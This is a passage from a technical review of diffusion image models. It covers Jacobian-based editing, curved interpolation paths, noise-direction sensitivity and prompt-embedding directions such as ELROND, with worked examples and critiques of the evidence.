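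Sakamoto and Sakamoto turned this into a measurement, the Critical Boundary Detector, which nudges a noisy state and records how much the denoising direction turns. In the most convincing test, they used a classifier to steer a small model, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, towards generating airplanes. Steering at all 250 steps produced an airplane every time, and steering at only about 10 steps, in the band where the detector showed instability, produced one 96 percent of the time. Steering at 11 steps in a noisier band succeeded 4 percent of the time, no more often than without steering.

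Their other evidence is weaker. In a two-dimensional experiment, they trained a model on a curve with two branches and recorded when each of 1,500 trajectories became 90 percent predictable. About 47 percent reached this point inside the predicted switching band, but trajectories spent 56 percent of their time there, so they were no more likely to reach it inside the band than elsewhere. The band was calculated for one fixed noise level, which may have blurred the comparison. Many of the trajectories that reached this point outside the band did so within a step or so of entering or leaving it.

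For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the researchers injected noise at different stages of generation and compared its effect on the picture with the detector's score. Over 30 runs, the average rank correlation was −0.58, with the effect measured by LPIPS. A negative correlation supports the theory because a low score marks a state that seems stable now but will become unstable at low noise. The prompt that combined a mountain and a lion was an exception, at +0.42. Injected noise generally matters less as generation proceeds, so any score with a steady trend over time would correlate with the noise's effect. The airplane experiment is better evidence because it directly compared two bands of similar length.

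The theory describes states along a single generation path, whereas a seed experiment compares many starting points. The two are connected because neighbouring noise latents can stay close for many steps, pass a caustic on opposite sides, and then separate. To test this, one could find a boundary by bisection, save the predicted clean images for the two latents on either side, find the step at which the images begin to diverge, and check whether the detector's reading peaks near that step.

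### Paths that curve around bad regions

A gradual sequence between two pictures does not have to follow the slerp arc. Saito and Matsubara, whose C-shaped example appeared earlier, search for a path that stays close to plausible noisy pictures. Their method uses the score, the direction in which the probability of a noisy picture increases fastest. The score is the denoiser's noise estimate with its sign reversed and multiplied by a known scale.

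Near a sheet of plausible pictures, the score points back towards the sheet. The score hardly changes with movement along the sheet but changes a lot with movement off it. Suppose the plausible pictures lie along the horizontal axis of a plane, with a vertical spread of 0.5. The score at (x, y) is then (0, −4y). A step of 0.1 along the axis doesn't change the score, while a step of 0.1 away from the axis changes it by 0.4.

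Saito and Matsubara take this change as the length of the step. In terms of the Jacobian J of the score, a small move v has length ‖Jv‖. (Related work measures moves by the change they cause in h-space.) They never need to compute J, because for a path of N steps they can add up squared differences between neighbouring scores:

E = (N / 2) · Σ ‖s(xᵢ₊₁) − s(xᵢ)‖²

The procedure has four stages:

1. Invert two photographs with DDIM, but stop at 60 percent of the full noise schedule.
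2. Connect the two noisy states with slerp and place nine points between them.
3. Move the nine points for 500 rounds of gradient descent to reduce E, with the endpoints fixed.
4. Run the deterministic sampler from every point.

With these settings, the optimisation evaluates the score about 4,500 times per path, roughly ten times as often as inversion and generation together.

They tested the method on two Stable Diffusion 2 models with 90 pairs of pictures from MorphBench, a collection for image morphing. The two pictures show the same subject in the 24 animation pairs and different subjects, such as a lion and a tiger, in the 66 metamorphosis pairs. They added 100 pairs of animal faces and 100 pairs of celebrity faces, all with an LPIPS distance below 0.6. The baselines included linear interpolation, slerp, the norm-guided method, NoiseDiffusion and GeodesicDiffusion, which bends paths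 towards dense regions.

The results below are for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Path length is the sum of LPIPS distances between neighbouring pictures, and unevenness is the standard deviation of those distances.

| Pairs | Length: slerp | Length: GeodesicDiffusion | Length: Saito and Matsubara | Unevenness: slerp | Unevenness: Saito and Matsubara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 0.642 | 0.389 | 0.382 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
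| Metamorphosis | 1.082 | 1.016 | 0.974 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.702 | 0.659 | 0.632 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Animal faces | 0.867 | 0.816 | 0.761 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The curved paths were 40 percent shorter than slerp's for the animation pairs and 10 to 12 percent shorter for the others. Their steps were more even than slerp's only for the animation pairs. Slerp was clearly more even on the metamorphosis pairs, where abrupt changes are most likely. Picture quality also improved with the curved paths, with FID on Stable Diffusion 2.1 falling from 62.8 to 27.4 for the animation pairs and from 26.1 to 21.0 for animal faces.

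Some of the advantage over slerp may come not from curvature but from the prompt embedding, which Saito and Matsubara also tuned to each pair of photographs, following GeodesicDiffusion. On the animation pairs, reconstruction error at the endpoints was 0.00018 for their method and 0.00040 for slerp. The optimisation never moves the endpoints, so a better path can't explain this difference, and the tuned embedding probably does. GeodesicDiffusion is the fairer comparison because its error was similar, at 0.00019. The new paths were 2 to 7 percent shorter than those from GeodesicDiffusion.

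The strongest evidence comes from video, where the correct intermediate image is known. Saito and Matsubara interpolated between the first and third of three consecutive frames and compared the midpoint with the real second frame. On 56 clips of people, their method had a mean squared error of 0.0020, compared with 0.0034 for GeodesicDiffusion and 0.0061 for slerp. It also had the lowest error on the two other sets of clips. However, neighbouring frames are very similar, so this test does not show how well the method works at a boundary between two subjects.

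### When to use a curved path

A curved path is better when the goal is to produce a sequence of images, as in morphing or filling in a missing video frame. It is less suited to studying the model, because the optimisation suppresses the abrupt changes that a researcher wants to find.

Part of this happens because E sums squared differences. If the score changes by 0.05 in nine steps and by 0.55 in one, the changes add up to 1 and their squares to 0.325. Ten equal changes of 0.1 also add up to 1, but their squares add up to only 0.1. Gradient descent can therefore lower E by crowding points around a steep place without going around it. The sequence then looks gradual because more of its samples fall within the transition. Dividing each change in the picture by the distance moved in noise space reveals the crowding.

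The optimised path may also cross a boundary where the change is gentlest. If mountains and lions occupy separate regions, every path between them crosses the boundary, but an optimised path is a poor guide to how steep that boundary usually is. Slerp is more useful for measuring steepness because its arc does not depend on the model's response.

Other parts of the set-up can also make the results harder to interpret. Stopping inversion at 60 percent leaves traces of both photographs in the noisy states, so the path does not test how the seed-to-image map behaves from pure noise. After the prompt embedding is tuned, the images no longer show how the model responds to the original prompt. For the metamorphosis pairs, Saito and Matsubara also interpolated between two prompts, so a sudden change could come from either the noise or the text.

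A curved path can help show whether a jump along a slerp path reflects a boundary between two kinds of picture. If the curved path connects the same two pictures gradually, even after correcting for distance and with the prompt held fixed, the jump is specific to the slerp arc. If the curved path changes just as steeply somewhere, that is stronger evidence of a boundary than the slerp jump alone, though gradient descent may have missed a more gradual path. Starting the search from several different initial paths makes that less likely.

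## Measuring which noise directions change the picture and which leave it fixed

Bisection measures how fast the picture changes along one line. To compare all the directions at a point, researchers use the Jacobian, whose singular directions are ordered by how much a small move along each one changes the output. Some take the Jacobian of the predicted clean image at a single noise level, which involves only one run of the denoiser. Others take the Jacobian of the whole seed-to-image map, which involves every step of generation. A move that doesn't change the prediction at one noise level can still change the finished picture.

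### Editing with the Jacobian of the predicted clean image

LOCO Edit (short for low-rank controllable editing) is a method that Chen and colleagues first released in 2024. It uses the Jacobian J of the predicted clean image x̂₀ with respect to the noisy state xₜ. The singular value decomposition splits J into separate terms:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in the noisy state, uᵢ is the pattern it produces in the predicted clean image x̂₀, and the singular value σᵢ is how strong the effect is. A short step of length λ along vᵢ changes x̂₀ by about λσᵢuᵢ.

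To edit only the eyes in a portrait, the method works as follows:

1. Invert the picture to a noise level between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0 is clean and 1 is pure noise.
2. Mark the eyes. Find the five leading singular directions for the marked pixels alone and choose one of them, v.
3. Find the five leading singular directions for all the other pixels.
4. Subtract from v its components along those five directions, and rescale the result to length 1.
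5. Add a multiple of this direction to the noisy state once, then run DDIM to the end.

Step 4 is the null-space projection. If v has an overlap of 0.6 with one outside direction and none with the others, subtracting 0.6 times that direction leaves a vector of length 0.8. After rescaling, a move along this vector has no component in that outside direction. Despite its name, the projection removes only the five outside directions with the strongest effects, so the rest of the picture can still change through the many weaker ones.

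The power method finds the singular directions without computing the full Jacobian J. It multiplies a trial direction by J and then by its transpose Jᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. For the toy generator at a = 1.5, b = 0.5, where the rows of J are (2, 2) and (4, 0), starting from (0, 1) gives (0.71, 0.71), then (0.95, 0.32), then (0.97, 0.24). The exact answer is (0.97, 0.23). To find several directions, the method runs on a group of vectors and makes them perpendicular again after every round.

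Human judges rated 80 percent of LOCO Edit's local edits as successful, meaning that the target changed and the rest did not. The next best method, Blended Diffusion, reached 55 percent, although it changed the pictures less overall (LPIPS of 0.03 against 0.08). Directions found on one picture also worked on others 91 percent of the time, partly because most of the faces and flowers in the datasets are centered in the frame. Chen and colleagues found that directions still worked when positions differed moderately, but that a direction did almost nothing in a picture without the corresponding feature.

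Most of these tests used models without prompts. Chen and colleagues also adapted the method to DeepFloyd IF, Stable Diffusion and a faster variant of Stable Diffusion, but they present that version as a way to study text-to-image models, not as a better editing method.

### What the singular directions describe

For an ideal denoiser, J has a statistical meaning. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, use the fact that it is proportional to the covariance of the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy state. In the notation used for DDIM,

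J = √αₜ / (1 − αₜ) · Cov(x₀ | xₜ)

If the noise hides whether a person is smiling but not which way they face, the plausible clean pictures differ around the mouth, so a leading singular direction changes the mouth. A direction has no effect if the plausible pictures don't vary along it. This relationship no longer holds exactly under classifier-free guidance, which extrapolates from the model's conditional and unconditional predictions.

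Graikos and colleagues compared three generators trained on ImageNet. The generators with better FID had larger leading eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle steps, and a guidance strength of 4 widened the gap. The error in the predicted clean image did not distinguish the models this way. Changing the training to strengthen the leading responses improved generation, so a good denoiser does not simply ignore small changes in its input.

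Their version of the power method replaces derivatives with differences between two runs of the denoiser, and it multiplies only by the Jacobian J, never by Jᵀ. It therefore finds eigenvectors, which match the singular directions only if J is symmetric, as it is for an ideal denoiser but not necessarily for a trained network. In a small U-Net trained on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that J was close to symmetric only at noise levels below 0.1 and between 0.6 and 0.7. *JIVE* (2026), which uses Jacobians to make samples more varied, reports that the leading eigenvector and singular vectors agree closely in many-step models and less closely in distilled models, which need only a few steps.

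Each row of the Jacobian describes how one output value responds to all the inputs, and the row's sum is that value's response to a uniform brightening of the noisy state. *JaRS* (2026) uses these sums to locate regions that a model has memorised from its training data. At intermediate noise levels, content that the model has not memorised keeps its average brightness, apart from a known scale factor.

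### How many directions matter

Chen and colleagues counted the singular directions needed to account for 98 percent of the sum of squared singular values, then divided by the total number of directions. This rank ratio is 1 if every direction is needed. They measured it along 15 generation paths per model, using a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10, transformers trained on CelebA faces and ImageNet, and DeepFloyd IF with a single prompt.

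The curve had the same U shape in all of them, with a ratio close to 1 near pure noise and near the clean picture, and below 0.1 for noise levels from 0.2 to 0.7. A high ratio at the clean end makes sense, because a denoiser given a nearly clean picture should return it almost unchanged, including its fine detail. At the noisy end, the formula for x̂₀ divides by √αₜ, which is close to zero, so small errors in the network's noise estimate can spread a response over every direction.

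A ratio below 0.1 can still mean many active directions. A ratio of 0.1 is about 307 directions in the CIFAR-10 model, which has 3,072 input numbers, and about 1,229 in DeepFloyd IF's 64-by-64 stage. The other directions also have some effect. If 10 percent of the directions share 98 percent of the squared response equally, and the rest share the remainder equally, each weak direction has about a twentieth of the effect of a strong one. A random direction, which mixes strong and weak ones, has about a third. With a ratio of 0.01, a random direction would have about a tenth of the effect of a strong one.

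*GeoEdit* (2026) reports a different curve, in which its rank measure falls during generation and is lowest near the end, where the Jacobian's rank ratio rises. But *GeoEdit* computes its measure by applying PCA to a collection of samples, so it measures how widely those samples spread, not how the denoiser responds to an arbitrary perturbation. Samples can lie close to a low-dimensional linear subspace while the denoiser still responds to perturbations that leave it.

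The result also depends on which output the researcher examines. Rearranging the formula for the predicted clean image gives

√(1 − αₜ) · (Jacobian of the noise estimate) = I − √αₜ · J

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A direction that does nothing to the predicted clean image therefore passes in full into the noise estimate. The Jacobian of the noise estimate must have high rank wherever J has low rank, and Chen and colleagues measured exactly this. When they searched for edits with the noise estimate instead, the success rate fell from 80 to 37 percent.

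The same algebra applies to flow matching, where the velocity's Jacobian is (I − J) / σ. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), a method for removing concepts from flow-matching models, relies on this Jacobian having low rank. That can't hold at a noise level where J, the Jacobian of the predicted clean image, also has low rank, because the ranks of J and I − J add up to at least the full dimension. However, it correctly warns that large null-space moves can carry the latent into unlikely regions and produce artifacts or lost texture.

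### What the linearity test leaves open

An editor needs to know how far the straight-line approximation behind these directions holds. Chen and colleagues compared the actual prediction after a step of length λ with the linear one:

f(xₜ + λΔx) versus f(xₜ) + λJΔx

Here f is the function that gives the predicted clean image, and Δx has length 1. At noise levels near 0.7, the two had nearly the same length and direction, even at λ = 40. That is a long step, since pure noise in the CIFAR-10 model has a length of about 55. The same step gave much larger errors near the clean end.

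Chen and colleagues do not specify how they chose Δx, which strongly affects how demanding the test is. If Δx is random, most of it lies in directions where a low-rank map responds weakly, so both versions predict little change and the test is easy to pass. A step of 40 along a leading singular direction would be a much harder test.

The scores can also be high when the linear formula is wrong, because they compare whole pictures instead of changes. Suppose f(xₜ) has length 50, and the predicted and actual changes each have length 2 and are perpendicular to each other and to f(xₜ). The two whole outputs then have identical lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.998, although the linear formula got the direction of the change completely wrong. Comparing the changes themselves, f(xₜ + λΔx) − f(xₜ) and λJΔx, would give a cosine similarity of 0.

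The edits provide better evidence because they use leading directions. In the published examples, for λ from −15 to 15, increasing λ strengthens the edit and reversing its sign reverses the edit. A range of 40 has not been demonstrated for the leading directions.

### A model made of flat subspaces

Chen and colleagues explain the low rank with a simplified picture of the data, a mixture of low-rank Gaussians. Each picture belongs to one of several classes, each class fills a flat subspace with Gaussian variation, and the subspaces are perpendicular to each other. The ideal predicted clean image is then a weighted sum of projections:

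x̂₀ = √αₜ · (w₁P₁xₜ + … + w_K P_K xₜ)

Pₖ projects onto the subspace of class k, and the weight wₖ is the probability of that class given xₜ. For subspaces of equal dimension, wₖ is proportional to exp(αₜ‖Pₖxₜ‖² / (2(1 − αₜ))).

Take pictures of three pixels. Class 1 varies only in the first pixel, class 2 varies only in the second, and the third is always zero. If αₜ = 0.64 and xₜ = (1.5, 0.5, 0.4), the weights are 0.855 and 0.145, and the predicted clean picture is (1.03, 0.06, 0). Differentiating gives

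| Change in | per unit of pixel 1 | per unit of pixel 2 | per unit of pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted pixel 1 | 1.08 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Predicted pixel 2 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Predicted pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The singular values are 1.10, 0.14 and 0, so the rank is 2. This is the sum of the dimensions of the two classes, which the theory proves is the maximum possible rank. The third pixel is a true null direction at every noise level and for a move of any size, because it is always zero in clean images and the denoiser treats any other value there as noise.

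Based on the Jacobian, raising the second pixel by 2 should change the prediction by a length of about 0.41. The prediction actually moves by 2.13, to (0.03, 1.94, 0), because the larger pixel value makes class 2 the more probable explanation. A direction with a small singular value can therefore still lead to another class.

The theory also bounds the error of the linear approximation by a quantity that grows with αₜ / (1 − αₜ). This ratio falls from 1.78 at αₜ = 0.64 to 0.11 at αₜ = 0.1, which is consistent with the better linearity at high noise. But the rank bound holds at every noise level, so the theory explains the bottom of the U-shaped curve but not the rise at either end, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

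In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the mixture describes real pictures. They fitted it to four datasets and compared its output with that of a trained U-Net given the same starting noise, then did the same with a single Gaussian, which has no classes. The mixture's output was 21 percent closer to the U-Net's than the single Gaussian's was on small pictures of clothing, but only 7 percent closer on CIFAR-10 and 3 percent closer on faces. So for photographs, the single Gaussian captures most of what the mixture does.

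### From one noise level to the finished picture

A move that leaves the predicted clean image unchanged still changes the noise estimate, which DDIM uses to compute the next state. If αₜ = 0.64 and the next level has αₛ = 0.81, such a move of length 1 shifts the next state by √(1 − 0.81) / √(1 − 0.64), or about 0.73. At that level, the shift may change the denoiser's prediction of the clean image.

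Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, work with a case simple enough to follow from start to finish. They replace the training pictures by a single Gaussian with the same mean μ and covariance Σ, the table of how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. Starting from standard Gaussian noise z, the ODE then ends at approximately

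picture = μ + Σ^(1/2) · z

Along each principal component of the training pictures, this map multiplies the noise by √λ, where λ is the variance of the pictures along that component. A pattern in the noise becomes the same pattern in the picture, so if the noise is slightly higher on the left and the training pictures vary in left-to-right brightness, the finished picture will be brighter on the left.

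For two components with variances 100 and 0.01, and a noisy state equal to the picture plus σ times the noise, the sensitivities are:

| Function | Variance 100 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted clean image, σ = 10 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| Predicted clean image, σ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Predicted clean image, σ = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Finished picture, per unit of starting noise | 10 | 0.1 |

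At σ = 1, a step of 1 along the weaker component changes the predicted clean image by only 0.0099, so the component looks like a null direction, but the same step changes the finished picture by 0.0995, about ten times as much. At σ = 0.01, the denoiser responds to the component almost fully. The rank ratio may rise near the clean end because weak components become active one after another as σ falls.

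### Preferred axes in the starting noise

Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the map from noise to pictures determines which directions change the picture. Wang and colleagues made these directions visible in a U-Net trained on faces at 64 by 64 pixels. They scaled the components of a noise latent up or down along chosen principal components of the training data, then generated a picture from the result.

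Shrinking the top 50 components gave a cleanly separated face on a grey background, while amplifying them produced artifacts. Shrinking the top 200 gave an even simpler and more uniform face. Changing the bottom 200 left the picture almost the same. The top 50 are only 0.4 percent of the 12,288 directions, yet they control much of the picture. In photographs, the components with the most variance are mainly smooth, large-scale patterns, so this result agrees with the earlier finding that the low-frequency part of the noise sets the layout and colour.

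However, doubling 50 components gives them four times the variance the model expects, even though it increases the latent's length by only about 0.6 percent. Some of the artifacts may come from that mismatch. Replacing the 50 components with those of another random latent would avoid the problem, because the result would have the same distribution as a fresh draw. It would also show whether these components alone can transfer one picture's layout to another.

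The axes can also be measured without assuming that the data are Gaussian. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) estimates the leading singular directions of the complete map from noise to picture for a model trained on CIFAR-10. The first few directions changed the shape of an aircraft, or the front or side of a car, without changing what the object was. JIVE reports that random directions generally did not change the finished picture meaningfully. The singular values fell rapidly in the two distilled models for which it plots them.

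The seed-to-image map still has no exact null space, because the ODE is one to one. In *Determinism of Randomness*, Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) conclude that exact null directions appear only after a step that discards information, such as a CLIP or DINO network that gives many pictures the same description. That is correct, but the Gaussian example shows that the map can shrink one direction a hundred times more than another without discarding anything, and moving the seed along the shrunken direction may not visibly change the picture.

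### Agreement between separately trained networks

If the axes come from the data, two networks trained on similar data should turn the same noise into similar pictures. Wang and colleagues tested this with two sets of 30,000 face photographs that had no picture in common. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each set and gave all four networks the same starting noise. All four produced similar faces, which were closer to each other than to the nearest training photographs, so copying can't explain the similarity.

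The Gaussian formula, which contains no neural network, produced recognisably similar faces from the same noise. To test whether shared statistics cause the agreement, the researchers split the photographs along their second principal component so that the sets had different means or variances. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less.

Wang and colleagues recount that two studies from 2024 had already reported the effect. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that networks trained on separate parts of a dataset produced very similar pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the same dataset and found that the match held across different architectures, training objectives and samplers, as long as the sampler was deterministic. Generative adversarial networks did not show this match. Rotating such a network's latent space doesn't change the collection of pictures it generates, so each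 training run produces its own arrangement. A diffusion model's latent space can't be rotated in this way, because the data distribution determines the correct denoiser at every noise level.

Agreement depends on the amount of data and training. When trained on 1,000 pictures or fewer, the face networks mostly reproduced their training pictures. From about 3,000, they began to generate new ones, and agreement improved as the training sets grew. Large-scale components converged first, while fine details needed more pictures. In longer training runs, a network's output first approached the Gaussian prediction, then moved away from it as agreement with the other network declined.

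The Gaussian theory also predicts that networks will disagree most on noise latents with large values along the leading components. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, the rank correlation between predicted and actual disagreement over 1,000 latents was 0.33. The networks disagreed far more than the theory predicts, so it identifies some of the difficult latents but does not explain most of the disagreement.

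These experiments used small models that work directly on pixels, without prompts. We should not expect the same agreement between text-to-image systems with different image encoders, because each encoder arranges its image latents differently, so the same noise array has no shared meaning across the systems.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

Yan and colleagues look for noise directions that matter for a particular prompt. At a high noise level, they run the denoiser once with the prompt and once without it, and take the difference between the two outputs. They remove the part of this difference that points along the noise latent, take a short step along what remains, rescale the latent to its original length, and then sample as usual.

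They compared this direction with 32 random ones of the same length, using an image-recognition network to measure how much the finished picture changed. In FLUX, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image, the prompt-based direction changed the picture more than any of the 32 random ones, and 2.0 to 2.5 times as much as their average. On FLUX, a network trained on human preferences scored the pictures 10.47 on average before the step and 10.67 after it, over 48 prompts with eight latents each. In example pictures, steps in a random direction or in one computed from an unrelated prompt did not reliably add what the prompt asked for.

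This is good evidence that the direction is useful, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that nearly all directions leave a picture's meaning unchanged. If 1 percent of the directions mattered equally and the rest did nothing, a step confined to that 1 percent would have about ten times the effect of a random step. A factor of two would fit a map in which a quarter of the directions matter, but it would also fit a much smaller sensitive subspace that only partly contains the prompt-based direction. The experiment can't distinguish these two cases.

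Two other measurements do not settle the matter. Yan and colleagues report that more than 96 percent of the prompt-based direction's squared length lies in an estimated 16-dimensional sensitive space. But they built that space from 33 directions that included the prompt-based direction, which had the largest effect, so a high figure was likely. They also tested six random directions at a time in Z-Image and found an effective rank of about 5.4 out of a possible 6. The result would be similar whether a few hundred directions mattered or all of them, and Yan and colleagues caution that the test does not estimate the full rank.

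### What "fixed" means

The two-point example from the previous section, where a noisy state x came from either −1 or +1, shows that a claim about which noise directions change the picture depends on many conditions. The slope of the predicted clean value with respect to x is the variance of the plausible clean values divided by σ², the variance of the noise.

The effect of a direction depends on the starting point. At σ = 0.5, the slope is 4 at x = 0 and about 0.005 at x = 1, so moving in the same direction changes the output a lot between the two answers and very little near one of them.

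At x = 0.1, the slope is 0.99 at noise level σ = 1, 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 0.66 at σ = 0.2. Because the slope rises and then falls as σ decreases, a measurement at one noise level can't replace measurements at the others.

The effect of a noise direction also depends on the prompt. If a prompt rules out −1, the prediction is +1 for every x, and the slope is zero everywhere. With a vaguer prompt, the same change in x can determine whether the outcome is −1 or +1. Chen and colleagues note that researchers still lack a geometric account of how the active subspaces for different prompts relate.

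How much a direction changes the picture depends on the step size. At σ = 0.5, moving from x = −1 to −0.9 changes the prediction by less than 0.001, while continuing to x = 1 changes it by about 2. Similarly, a short step along a random direction in a noise latent usually changes the picture little, but rotating the latent 90 degrees toward that direction produces an unrelated latent and a different picture.

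A test of whether a noise direction leaves the picture unchanged should check the finished picture as well as the predicted clean image, and compare the effect with that of equally long steps along random directions and leading singular directions. Increasing the step until the picture changes gives the range over which the direction leaves it fixed. Repeating the test with other noise latents and prompts shows whether that range is typical. The same precautions apply to null directions of the prompt embedding, where the text vectors change and the noise stays constant.

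## Mapping what a prompt can express by varying its embedding

For a fixed prompt, each noise latent gives one picture from a distribution, and changing the prompt embedding changes that distribution. For "a picture of an elf", different noise latents might produce Christmas helpers and armoured archers in the proportions the model has learned, while a shift in the embedding might turn nearly every elf into an archer. A researcher can study such a shift by comparing two pictures made from the same noise latent, one at each embedding, or by comparing large sets of pictures generated at each.

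During training, the denoiser receives only embeddings that the text encoder computed from real captions. A point between two of these embeddings may not correspond to any possible wording, and no rescaling like LOL can correct that. A search of embedding space can therefore find images that no prompt would produce.

### Interpolating between two prompts

The simplest way to interpolate between two embeddings is to average them row by row. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an embedding has 77 rows of 768 numbers, one row per token, and short prompts are padded to fill the rows. Averaging therefore blends tokens that happen to share a position. Between "a dog on a beach" and "a small brown dog on a beach", it mixes "dog" with "small" and the second "a" with "dog".

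*Which Way from B to A* (Karris, Flores and colleagues, 2025) points out that the order of the rows makes no difference to this model's denoiser, and shuffling them leaves the picture unchanged. Swapping two rows swaps the tokens' keys and values together, so cross-attention computes the same average. Word order in the prompt still matters, because the text encoder computes each row from the words and their positions.

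Row order matters in interpolation because it determines which vectors are averaged together. Suppose one embedding has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same rows in reverse. Both give the same picture, but at the midpoint between them both rows are (0.5, 0.5), so the picture changes along the path and then changes back.

Karris and colleagues instead treat each embedding as an unordered set of vectors. They choose the pairing σ that minimises the total squared distance

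Σ ‖xᵢ − y_σ(i)‖²

and then move each pair along a straight line, (1 − t) · xᵢ + t · y_σ(i). In the example above, each vector pairs with its own copy and nothing moves. This is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one set of points onto another at the lowest total cost.

They tested the method on 10,000 pairs of photo captions, 1,000 in each of ten similarity bands based on human ratings. For each pair of captions, they interpolated with the optimal pairing, the original row order and a random pairing, using the same seed, and measured the average LPIPS distance between neighbouring pictures. The optimal pairing gave significantly smoother sequences than the original order in the six most similar bands, and there was no significant difference in the other four. This makes sense because many vectors in similar captions have a close match, which the original order often misses.

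The size of the improvement is less clear. With 1,000 pairs per band, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and the published example sequences are ones with large differences. In some of these, the other two pairings produced objects that appear at neither end, like the room in Schaerf's line from a dog to an astronaut. The experiment also covers only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a denoiser that adds position information to the text tokens would not ignore their order.

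### ELROND: finding directions from pairs of pictures

Interpolation needs two prompts, so it can explore only variation that the researcher already knows how to describe. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, look for variation within a single prompt, mainly in the text-to-image model SDXL and a faster version of it, SDXL-DMD. For the word "cat", their method works as follows:

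1. Generate 10,000 pictures from "A picture of a cat" with different noise latents.
2. Choose two of them, A and B. Encode A as an image latent and add noise at the highest level.
3. Run the denoiser once with the prompt. The reconstruction loss is the squared error between the predicted clean image and B's image latent.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the vector for "cat", which has 2,048 numbers, while holding the other tokens fixed. A small move against the gradient brings the prediction closer to B.
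5. Repeat this for 10,000 pairs and decompose the gradients into a set of directions.
6. Add a multiple of one direction to the vector for "cat" and generate a picture as usual.

At the highest noise level, almost nothing of A remains in the noisy state, and the predicted clean image is close to the model's average cat. The loss therefore mainly compares this average with B. Working at one noise level saves a lot of computation, and gradients from the highest level moved pictures slightly closer to their targets than those from lower levels (a DreamSim distance of 0.404 against 0.415). But using only the highest level may miss variation in fine details, which the model determines later.

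Skierś and colleagues decompose the gradients in two ways. With PCA, they keep each component that explains more than 2.5 times the average share of the variance, which leaves between 65 and 95 directions per concept. Two separate sets of pictures of the same concept, such as cats, gave subspaces that overlapped by 93 percent on average. The second method is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of 2,048 directions and rebuilds each gradient from only 32 of them.

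The number of PCA directions depends on the threshold, and the number of autoencoder directions depends on the dictionary size, so neither number measures how many ways a cat can vary. For "monster", making the dictionary 32 times larger raised the number of directions in use from 1,497 to 9,228.

### Do the gradients find the directions that matter?

Skierś and colleagues argue that their gradients lie in the space of effective directions, meaning those that change the distribution of pictures. Let J be the Jacobian of the predicted clean image with respect to the token's vector. By the chain rule,

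gradient = 2 · Jᵀ · (prediction − B)

In a small example, the vector has three numbers and the picture has two pixels. Raising the first number by 1 raises the first pixel by 2, raising the second number by 1 raises the second pixel by 1, and changing the third number has no effect. If the prediction differs from B by (−0.4, 0.2), the gradient is (−1.6, 0.4, 0). Its third entry is zero for any B, because multiplying by Jᵀ removes every direction that does not affect the prediction.

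An ideal denoiser predicts an average over the images that the prompt allows, so changing the embedding without changing the distribution of those images has no effect on any prediction. All ineffective directions are therefore null directions of J, and the gradient is orthogonal to them.

This reasoning holds for an ideal denoiser, but it doesn't show that the gradients cover all the effective directions. In the toy example, if the second pixel of every sampled picture equals the predicted value, the second entry of every gradient is zero, even though the second number affects the picture. Similarly, some change to the vector for "cat" may produce blue cats, but if the sampled cats are never blue, the gradients will barely contain that change. PCA then favours directions along which the pictures vary a lot and the prediction responds strongly.

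The argument is also of little use if a trained network responds slightly to almost every direction, as the seed-to-image map does to changes in the noise, because there would then be no exact null directions to exclude. The directions found from the gradients would matter only to the extent that the network responds more strongly along them than along others.

Skierś and colleagues generated 2,000 pairs of pictures per concept, with each pair showing the picture before and after a shift in the embedding. For "cat", shifts along the directions they found changed the picture by an average DreamSim distance of 0.230, compared with 0.068 for random shifts of the same length. For all five concepts they tested, these directions changed the picture about three times as much as random ones.

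A small effective subspace would produce roughly the observed factor of 3. On average, the 77 PCA directions for "cat" contain 77 / 2,048, or 3.8 percent, of a random direction's squared length, which is 19 percent of its length. If only those directions mattered and the effect grew in proportion to the step, a random step would have 19 percent of the effect of a step along a found direction. The measured figure is 30 percent, perhaps because the model also responds to some directions outside the subspace or because DreamSim levels off for large changes. Testing random directions at right angles to the found ones would help separate these explanations.

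The comparison is also valid only if a different picture from the same noise means a different distribution. This holds for an ideal diffusion model, because the distribution determines the whole map from noise to pictures. It may not hold for SDXL-DMD, which Skierś and colleagues use for many of their other experiments, because that model is trained to match the distribution of finished pictures rather than the path to them. Shifting its embedding could partly reassign the same pictures to different noise latents. Comparing large sets of pictures would show whether this happens.

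### A test with known dimensions

Skierś and colleagues also trained a small diffusion model on 100,000 synthetic images, each showing one shape. Squares varied only in their three colour values, triangles also varied in size, and circles varied in colour, size, and horizontal and vertical position. The effective subspaces for squares, triangles and circles should therefore have 3, 4 and 6 dimensions.

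Each attribute had an input between 0 and 1 that set the range of values the attribute could take. An input of 0.5 allowed any value from 0.1 to 0.9, an input of 0.7 allowed values from 0.5 to 0.9, and an input of 0.9 allowed only one value. This imitates the way "a cat" allows many sizes and "a big cat" allows fewer. A linear layer turned the inputs into an embedding of 64 numbers.

They collected gradients at 20 noise levels, estimated the number of dimensions with VAEase, an existing method, and kept that many PCA components. Recall is the share of the true subspace that the recovered subspace covers, and precision is the share of the recovered subspace that lies inside the true one.

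| Shape | True dimensions | Estimated dimensions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
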